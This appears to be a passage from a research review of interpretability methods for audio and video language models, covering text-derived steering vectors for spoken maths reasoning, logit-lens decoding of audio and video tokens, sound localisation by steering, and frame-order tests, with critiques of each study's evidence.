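Steering can also encourage a model to reason in steps. Ieong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Nudging Hidden States*, ran 100 written maths problems through four audio models, with and without a short cue to reason step by step. They averaged the difference at the final prompt token and added it in the last few layers while the models worked on spoken questions. For comparison, they also computed a vector from synthetic recordings of the same problems. These are the average accuracies on four sets of spoken maths and science questions:

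| Model | Reasoning cue only | Vector from text | Vector from speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 50.7% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 57.9% | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 77.7% | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 31.5% | 35.9% | 31.9% |

Vectors taken from text raised accuracy on speech by an average of 2.5 points, compared with 1.4 for vectors taken from speech. In Voxtral, the text vector came close to its best performance with 10 written problems, while the speech vector needed about 40 recordings. But on college-level maths, the text vector lowered accuracy in three models and left it unchanged in the fourth. Most of Audio Flamingo 3's improvement came from elementary maths, where accuracy rose from 30.4% to 42.9%.

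Ieong and colleagues chose the layers and steering strength on a separate set of spoken problems, so only the vector came from text. They did not compare it with a random vector. The vector also acts in the last three to five layers, where it can change how the model writes its answer without changing how it represents the audio. The results support using written problems to improve spoken reasoning, but they are weak evidence that audio tokens share a reasoning direction with text.

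### Tone and other sounds

All of these tests concern the words in the recording. For tone of voice, researchers mostly build tools from audio. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) computes emotion directions for the speech model Moshi from real recordings, and *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains its dictionaries on sequences of text and speech tokens. Neither tests whether a text-derived direction works on tone. Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer on recordings with accents, emphasis and laughter, but only 3 of 200 attacks succeeded without steering, so the test shows little about whether steering helps.

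The logit lens is the main text-derived tool that researchers have applied to sound itself. *AudioLens* (2025) uses it to trace auditory attributes through a model's layers, and *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applies it to the audio tokens of Qwen3-Omni-30B. The second paper also has a useful control for checking whether a tool detects tone. It gives the model the same clip as sound and as a written description that omits the emotion, and asks the same question both times. A tool that scores both versions alike is probably detecting the words or the described events rather than the tone.

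*Steering Where to Listen* (Lin and Lee, 2026) uses a steering vector to find when a sound occurs in a recording. The vector comes from comparing activations for the same audio under two instructions, one of which asks where a named sound occurs. Again, only the text differs, but the audio is present, so the vector isn't text-derived. Lin and Lee added it to Qwen2-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3 and selected the window of the recording whose share of attention rose most. On 500 artificial recordings of three animal sounds or spoken languages in a row, that window covered 61% and 69% of the correct interval on average, compared with 28% for a random window.

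Those averages include some weak results. For sounds at the beginning, steering Qwen2-Audio did no better than asking it when they occurred (both 37%). For sounds in the middle, Audio Flamingo 3 reached 48%, not far above the 42% expected by chance. The sounds never overlapped, and the method was given their length in advance, so real recordings of a kitchen or a street would be much harder.

### Decoding video into words

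*CIRCUITPROBE* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to video tokens in LLaVA-NeXT, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL. Words for the relevant objects and actions were rare in the early layers, became much more common in the middle-to-late layers, and then levelled off. Neo and colleagues found a similarly late pattern for still images, where LatentLens recovered many early-layer words that the logit lens missed.

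Zhang and colleagues then replaced the tokens covering an important object with an average image token. In LLaVA-NeXT's video version, replacing these tokens (354 on average) reduced accuracy on open-ended questions to 17% of its original level, while replacing 500 random tokens left it at 93%. This difference is partly due to how they selected examples, because they kept only those the model got wrong when the object was hidden. Putting the embedding of the object's name in the object's positions restored accuracy to 83%. The language model can therefore use a word embedding at a video position, but it may have just copied the word, since the questions asked for the object's name.

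The evidence on events is thinner. In one example, a video token still decoded to "sitting" after the person had begun to stand up, and changed to "standing" only gradually. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models describe one frame after another and don't represent the transition itself. They also changed the order of the frames in videos that the models had originally understood:

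| Model | Reversed | Shuffled | Neighbouring frames swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision, video version | 54.4% | 79.3% | 97.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, image version | 53.6% | 82.4% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 79.4% | 89.1% | 89.6% |

These accuracies are hard to interpret because reversing a video can change the correct answer. If someone opens a window and then mixes the fluids, the reversed clip shows the mixing first, so a model that tracks order should give a different answer. Accuracy dropped more for reversal than for shuffling, which could mean that the models track order to some extent.

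None of these experiments applies a text-derived probe or steering vector to the order of events. The safety results on video don't provide such a test either, since Wang and colleagues' similarity of 0.90 came from words shown on screen, and D'Incà and colleagues tested MARS without any harmless videos. A direct test would fit a probe on written descriptions of two events in both orders, then apply it to clips of the same events in both orders.
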